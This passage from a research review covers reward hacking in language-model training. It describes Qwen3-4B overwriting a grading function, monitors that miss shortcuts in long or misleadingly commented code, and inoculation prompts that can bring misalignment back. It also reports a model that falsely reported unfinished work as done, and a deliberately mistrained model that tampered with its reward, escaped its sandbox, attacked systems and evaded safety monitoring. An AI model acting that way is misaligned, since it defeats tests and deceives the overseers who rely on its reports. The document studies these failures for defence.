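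Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product, all meant to save time or tokens:

| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium, to shorten long waits | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted after an hour's idle time; because of a bug, the deletion then repeated on every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
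| Instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 in the final reply | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The bug left the model with less and less memory of why it had made its earlier choices, which looked to users like forgetfulness and odd decisions. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, concluded that the fault was in the harness, not the models. His conclusion rests on Anthropic's own account, which some users did not fully trust.

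Anthropic reports how the brevity instruction and the lower default effort affected quality, but gives no estimate for the bug. It tested the instruction by removing lines from the prompt, and one evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The instruction cannot explain Laurenzo's findings unless her audit included sessions from April 16 or later. Before lowering the default effort, Anthropic had measured only slightly worse results at the medium setting.

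Running the same tasks on the same model with the old settings would help separate the two explanations. If the settings caused the drop, effort should recover at once, while a habit learned in training would remain. Both causes can also occur together. The changes did not affect Opus 4.5, so they do not explain why Greenblatt saw it stop early and report unfinished work as done.

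## Experiments on preventing shortcuts during training

Most of the remedies described so far come from developers fixing their own training runs, often by making several changes at once and without repeating the run. That makes it hard to tell which change helped and how many shortcuts the checks missed. For a controlled comparison, researchers need a loophole they understand completely, so they can count every use of it.

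### A coding environment with one known loophole

In late 2025, researchers built such an environment from medium and hard problems on LeetCode, a website for practising programming. They used 992 problems for training and 113 for testing. They trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps with GRPO, sampling 16 attempts at each problem.

The harness graded each program by calling a function named run_tests(), and the prompt mentioned that name. If a program defined its own run_tests(), that version replaced the real tests, so an empty one would let any program pass. The prompt did not tell the model about this loophole. The tests were correct, so the model never had to choose between following the instructions and passing a faulty test, as it does in *ImpossibleBench*.

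Before training, Qwen3-4B replaced the tests in 0.09 percent of attempts. When trained without any countermeasure, it learned to do so in every run, usually within 80 to 100 steps. The researchers then tested the trained models on new problems that used other names for the grading function. In 79 percent of attempts, the program failed the real tests and passed only the model's replacements. In another 14 percent, the model solved the problem correctly but still replaced the tests.

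Models trained on the same problems with the loophole closed almost never replaced the tests. Because only the loophole changed, this comparison is much stronger evidence about cause than one between finished models from different developers. Towards the end of some runs, correct solutions with replaced tests became less common and wrong ones more common. Once a program supplies its own tests, solving the problem earns no extra reward, so the model can gradually stop solving it.

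### Penalising shortcuts or leaving them out

The researchers compared two ways of using a monitor that flags shortcuts. One subtracts a penalty from the reward of every flagged attempt. The other, which they call screening, leaves flagged attempts out of the update, so those attempts make the model neither more nor less likely to repeat the shortcut.

Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 attempts are shortcuts, and a monitor catches 90 percent of the shortcuts and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest attempts. It flags 90 shortcuts and 45 honest attempts, and the 10 shortcuts it misses still earn the full reward. The monitor is right 94.5 percent of the time, but a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 90 percent of the time.

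The effect on training depends on the size of the rewards. In the LeetCode experiment, a program earned 0.5 points for the right format and 3 more for passing the tests, and the penalty was 3. The table below assumes that a fifth of honest attempts succeed, which is about the untrained model's rate on the training problems. Its last column shows how strongly training pushes the model towards shortcuts. This is the shortcut's reward minus the average reward of all attempts in the update, averaged over all 100 shortcuts, with shortcuts left out of the update counting as zero. The calculation treats the 1,000 attempts as one group and omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

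| Treatment of flagged attempts | Average reward, honest | Average reward, shortcut | Push towards shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 1.10 | 3.50 | +2.16 |
| Left out | 1.10 | 3.50 | +0.24 |
| Penalty of 3 | 0.95 | 0.80 | −0.14 |
| Penalty of 4 | 0.90 | −0.10 | −0.90 |

Screening removes almost nine-tenths of the training pressure toward the shortcut. The rest remains because the 10 missed attempts earn full reward and the 90 caught ones do nothing to offset it. With a penalty, the caught attempts count against the shortcut.

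A penalty of 3 only just works here, and it fails on harder problems. When honest attempts never succeed, they average 0.35 points, while shortcuts average 0.80. Training would keep favouring the shortcut on any problem where honest attempts succeed less than 15 percent of the time, even though the monitor catches nine in ten shortcuts. A penalty of 4 would remove the shortcut's advantage at every level of difficulty, but it would also take another point from each wrongly flagged honest attempt.

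False alarms matter most when shortcuts are rare. At the untrained model's rate of 0.09 percent, 1,000 attempts would contain about one shortcut, and the same monitor would flag about 50 honest attempts along with it. Random errors mostly add noise, but if the monitor tends to flag features such as long programs or unusual function names, training will teach the model to avoid those instead.

### Results with exact and imperfect monitors

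The researchers first used an exact monitor, which ran the real tests and checked whether the program had replaced them. They then randomly reversed some of its verdicts to simulate monitors with 90 and 70 percent accuracy.

Two other monitors were closer to what a developer might have in practice. One was a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The researchers trained it on examples of honest programs and of shortcuts from models that had already learned to cheat. The other was a judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted with a list of typical shortcuts and a warning not to trust comments in the code. The researchers ran each combination three times.

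| Monitor | Accuracy during training | With a penalty | With flagged attempts left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | 100% | Almost no shortcuts | Shortcuts in 0.9% of test attempts |
| Probe | About 80% with the penalty | No shortcuts in tests | One of three runs learned the shortcut |
| Judge model | About 50% | No run ended with shortcuts above 20% | Two of three runs learned the shortcut |

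Even perfect screening let a few shortcuts through. It removed every attempt that passed only its own tests, but it kept correct solutions that had also replaced the tests. Because those solutions still earned a reward, replacing tests became more common, and some of the programs that did it were wrong.

The judge's accuracy fell from 67 percent on examples collected before training to about 50 percent on attempts during training, yet its penalty still worked. The judge caught about 85 to 95 percent of the shortcuts, and most of its mistakes were false alarms. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a monitor will prevent shortcuts. Developers need to know the share of shortcuts it catches and the share of honest attempts it flags.

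The probe even did better than the simulated monitor with 90 percent accuracy. Training with that monitor's penalty left shortcuts in 15 percent of test attempts on average. The researchers suggest that the probe may detect both early signs of a shortcut and the completed shortcut. But the 15 percent average comes from one failed run out of three, which is hardly distinguishable from no failures in three.

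### The cost in coding ability and the spread between runs

With the exact monitor, both methods produced models that solved more test problems than models trained without the loophole. The researchers did not expect this and could not explain it. They suggest that models may try shortcuts such as replacing the tests even when these cannot work, so discouraging the habit leaves more attempts for real solutions.

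The models learned less about programming when the monitors were less accurate. Across the runs, the correlation between monitor accuracy and final coding performance was 0.83 with screening and 0.75 with penalties. At equal accuracy, performance was 2.3 percentage points higher with screening than with penalties (95 percent interval, 0.3 to 4.3). A false alarm does more harm under a penalty because GRPO applies the penalty to the whole program, including the good parts. With the judge model, both methods noticeably reduced coding performance.

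Choosing a penalty therefore means giving up some ability for better protection, though the protection is less certain than the table suggests. Most runs ended with either almost no shortcuts or shortcuts in 40 to 60 percent of attempts, so an average over three runs mainly reflects how many failed. Four screening runs and one penalty run ended with shortcuts in more than 20 percent of attempts. If each method was tested with five monitors and three runs per monitor, that is 4 of 15 runs against 1 of 15, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. The arithmetic above gives a better reason than these counts to expect penalties to prevent more shortcuts.

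The failed penalty run, which used the monitor with 90 percent accuracy, closely matched that calculation. Around step 50, the monitor missed a few shortcuts, which earned more than the average attempt. By step 100, about a fifth of attempts were shortcuts, and these averaged about 0.8 points, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary failure.

Screening failed in a different way when the monitor flagged more than half of all attempts. Few attempts remained for the update, and few of those were correct, so a handful of missed shortcuts could make up most of the rewarded attempts. Shortcut-taking then spread within a few steps.

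### Monitors that become less accurate during training

The monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points over the course of runs in which the model learned the shortcut, and stayed roughly level or improved in the others. The judge was worst at classifying long programs, and in one failed run the average answer grew to more than 1,000 tokens, far longer than in other runs. In a failed run that used the probe, later programs contained more comments, some of which misdescribed the code.

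These patterns may arise because the monitor misses shortcuts more often in long programs. Those shortcuts then keep their reward more often, so training makes them more common, even if the model has no information about the monitor. But there were too few failed runs to rule out the reverse explanation, that answers grew longer for other reasons and the monitor then failed. Repeating the training with a monitor that is equally accurate at all lengths would help distinguish the two explanations.

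According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), penalising a model's reasoning can also make it less informative about what the model is doing, so the company avoids training on the reasoning.

### Why other Qwen models hardly learned to cheat

Qwen3-4B learned the shortcut quickly, but EleutherAI had trouble getting larger Qwen 3 models to learn shortcuts through reinforcement learning. It mainly trained the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions and tried many variations, including several turns with feedback. In one typical run, the gap between the rewards from the faulty verifier and a secure one grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Some of that gap came from honest attempts with bugs that weak tests had missed. Shortcuts became common only when the prompt explicitly told the models to look for them.

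EleutherAI tested whether the habit could spread by training models directly on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and testing them on 13 other kinds. When told to look for exploits, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B were about equally capable, each succeeding about 35 percent of the time. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS-20B still used exploits in about 25 percent of cases, compared with under 5 percent for Qwen3-32B.

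Qwen3-4B belongs to the same model family, so a difference between families cannot explain why it learned so fast. The environments probably matter more. Every LeetCode problem had the same loophole, and its prompt named the function to replace. With 16 problems in each step and 16 attempts at each, a starting rate of 0.09 percent means the model tries to replace the tests about once every four or five steps. Each success reinforces a trick that works on every other problem. If EleutherAI's 26 kinds of exploit were spread evenly over its roughly 750 problems, each would have worked on fewer than 30.

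Closing the most common loopholes may considerably slow a model's learning of shortcuts, even if many rarer loopholes remain. One could test this by training two copies of a model with the same total number of loopholes, all of one kind for one copy and all different for the other.

### What models learn along with the shortcut

Reward hacking can also affect behaviour outside the tasks where it earned a reward. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it harmful or deceptive in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In one case, models trained to write insecure code without warning the user also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

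MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking in 2025, in a reinforcement learning setup based on the company's production training. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Models that had learned to reward hack became misaligned more broadly. MacDiarmid's team then gave them ordinary safety training based on human preferences, using chat-like prompts. Misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained in some agentic tests.

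The team also tried inoculation prompting, telling the model during training that the shortcut is permitted. Cheating against instructions may teach a model to disregard instructions in general, which is less likely if the cheating is permitted. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate cheating with other bad behaviour during their initial training on text, and that the prompt interrupts this association. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent when the team tested the models without the prompt, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude.

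This result concerns the side effects of reward hacking. The LeetCode researchers also tested whether inoculation stops a model from using the shortcut later. During training, they added prompts that encouraged shortcuts, then removed them afterwards. Models from some runs then cheated rarely, while others cheated almost as much as models trained with no countermeasure. The most protective prompt described the loophole and gave passing the tests as the model's only aim. It also reduced coding performance the most, and a developer can write it only after finding the loophole.

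### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether inoculation removes misalignment or hides it. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When they then gave it harmless instructions, such as to be "maximally truth-seeking", it produced misaligned answers. The same harmless instructions did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

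Another experiment used questions whose answers matched facts about Adolf Hitler's life. Models trained without inoculation said their name was Hitler in 31 percent of answers to a question in the training format. The researchers also trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them gave that answer at most 1 percent of the time when tested without an instruction. When the training instruction was restored, the rate was close to 100 percent in the nine models for which inoculation had worked. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the persona back. A different inoculation prompt gave much better results, so the wording can matter a great deal.

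These experiments trained models on fixed examples, but in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts and usually writes out its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested the effects of both differences using deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the inoculation prompt was present.

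| Model | Answers used for training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Another model's | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Its own | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model's, written without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model's, written with reasoning that the team then removed | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | The same, with the reasoning kept | 3.1% |

Learning from its own answers helped GPT-4.1 and also removed the effect of prompts that only resembled the original, but it did not help Qwen3-32B in a similar test. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that written reasoning works as a longer inoculation because it gives an innocent explanation for each wrong answer. That can explain only part of the improvement in DeepSeek-V3.1, because most of the drop, from 18.4 to 6.3 percent, occurred in the version with the reasoning removed.

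The experiments did not include full reinforcement learning, so the size of the problem in Anthropic's production models is unknown. Reward hacking may also be easier to inoculate against than lying or a Nazi persona, because models associate it less strongly with other bad conduct. But the possible triggers are a practical worry, because a prompt that tells a model its only aim is to pass the tests is close to what an impatient programmer might type.

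Later work has found similar weaknesses. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies the inoculation earlier in training and marks the bad examples with an invented word. Every tested prompt containing that word raised misalignment. Prompts that denied the word applied, or replaced it with an English synonym, often did too, although the size of the effect varied widely between runs.

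Developers may be able to predict which prompts will bring back a behaviour that inoculation prompting suppressed. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares a model's internal activations on different prompts with its activations on the inoculation prompt. The more similar they are, the more strongly the behaviour returns, and this predicts the effect better than comparing the prompts' wording. Developers know their own inoculation prompts, so they could use this method to choose which other prompts to test before release.

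### Teaching values before the shortcut

A developer could also try to change what the model believes about the shortcut, instead of permitting it in each prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. One is an essay on how AI safety researchers came to value the discovery of exploits. The model then learned to cheat on programming problems based on those in *ImpossibleBench*, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran. The documents did not protect it from emergent misalignment. Training on documents that present a behaviour as acceptable thus seems to have less effect than permitting it in the prompt.

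*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tests character training, which tries to give a model stable values or rules. Versions of GPT-OSS-20B went through three stages of character training, then reinforcement learning on coding tasks with loopholes. Tests on *ImpossibleBench* showed that they still learned to reward hack. Mixing further training on the written principles into the reinforcement learning did not prevent this.

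Anthropic, by contrast, reports that including tasks designed to teach aligned behaviour can substantially reduce reward hacking. The two findings need not conflict, because Anthropic's model was much larger and its tasks may have been better suited to the purpose. Character training that fails in a model with 20 billion parameters might work in a stronger one, though a stronger model can also find more loopholes.

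### Anthropic's deliberately faulty training

The same research at Anthropic gives the clearest evidence so far of what reward hacking can do to a large model. In August 2026, the company reported training a model about the size of its Opus models on 80 environments from its own production work, to see what might happen without its usual precautions. Models had cheated in some of these environments during real training runs, and reviewers had found the others exploitable.

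The model learned to pursue high scores by harmful means. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its restricted environment and attacked internal systems and those of outside companies, in one case to obtain an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring so it could cheat. Another language model simulated the results of all its actions, so no real system was at risk.

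The model generally behaved well in tests that had no obvious grader, so an ordinary assessment could easily have missed the problem. Anthropic found no sign that the model tried to preserve itself or cared about rewards beyond the current task.

Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks in the same simulations, so the training probably caused them. However, this comparison cannot separate the effect of cheating from that of additional reinforcement learning. Training another copy for equally long on repaired versions of the 80 environments would help separate the two. All 80 environments were exploitable, which makes the set far worse than a normal one, so the result is better evidence of what can happen than of how often it will.

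The problem also occurs in normal training. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after it noticed signs of reward hacking. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding many caveats to its answers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a version from before these habits appeared and changed the training environments.

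In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for loopholes, broken tasks or wrong settings, and reinstated those only after repair. Returning to an earlier version works only if someone notices the behaviour soon enough, and automated review depends on how people respond to its warnings. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in training for longer.

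### Better verifiers and changing lists of shortcuts

The Qwen team also removes faulty tasks before training. *The Verification Horizon* describes a judge agent that opens each task's environment, runs commands and reads the tests. It decides whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. Measured against human verdicts, the setup that was best at judging whether the tests match reached an F1 score of 0.81 on that question and 0.91 on clarity. Judging the match is harder because the agent has to work out what the tests check.

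Faulty tasks were especially common among those that the model never solved. A developer who assumes that such tasks are merely difficult will keep training the model on tasks where only a shortcut can earn a reward. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

A verifier can also remove a shortcut by checking something closer to the real aim. When the Qwen team trained models to build web pages, it first used judges that scored the code and screenshots. The models learned to write increasingly long code, which raised the score. The team then had a program click, scroll and fill in forms in a real browser, and a judge scored what happened. Code length stayed stable and test scores were higher. Extra code that did nothing useful no longer improved the score, so the team didn't need a rule against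 long code.

For bug-fixing tasks, the team relied on its monitor for looked-up fixes and kept updating the monitor's list of shortcuts. The monitor reduced successful lookups and cut the share of all attempts that triggered it from 37.8 to 1.3 percent on average.

*The Verification Horizon* argues that this updating can never end, because no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves. The drop in monitor accuracy in the LeetCode experiment is consistent with this, but neither result shows that the updating can never end. Training one copy of the model with a list that keeps changing and another with the original list would show how quickly a fixed monitor becomes less effective.

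*RLVP* (2026) argues that programs are better at recognising forbidden actions than at judging an agent's progress, so developers should use automatic checks mainly to penalise bad moves and base the main reward on the final outcome. The argument is convincing for rules that do not affect success, such as leaving certain files alone. A shortcut that increases the reward is harder to deter, because the penalty must outweigh that increase after allowing for the cases the check misses. The penalties in *RLVP* also came from rules that people had identified by hand.

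### What a developer needs to know in advance

The remedies differ in how much a developer must know about a shortcut before training begins.

| Remedy | Knowledge needed beforehand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the route or penalising it with an exact check | The loophole | Does nothing about loopholes nobody has found |
| Flagging attempts with a list of patterns, a probe or a judge model | What the behaviour looks like | May lose accuracy as the behaviour changes |
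| Reviewing tasks before training | Signs of a faulty task | Reviewers miss faults or dismiss correct warnings |
| Inoculation with a general prompt | Neither the loophole nor the look of the behaviour | The model still learns the shortcut, and some prompts can bring misalignment back |
| Teaching values through character training or documents | Neither | Failed in two experiments, though Anthropic reports success with related training |

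When developers know the loophole, they should usually close it, as they did with false GPU timings and access to published fixes. An exact check used as a penalty can work almost as well and may be easier to add mid-run. For unknown loopholes, a judge model with a broad description of cheating is more useful than a list of commands. A method such as TRACE, which looks for suspiciously early answers, does not need a description. People still have to examine what both methods flag.

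Inoculation is best suited to the shortcuts that remain, but it may conflict with penalties. If a prompt permits a shortcut and training penalizes it, the model learns to ignore the permission. A developer might therefore use penalties on tasks where the monitor is reliable and inoculation on the others. Before relying on this division, the developer should test the trained model with both ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble the inoculation.
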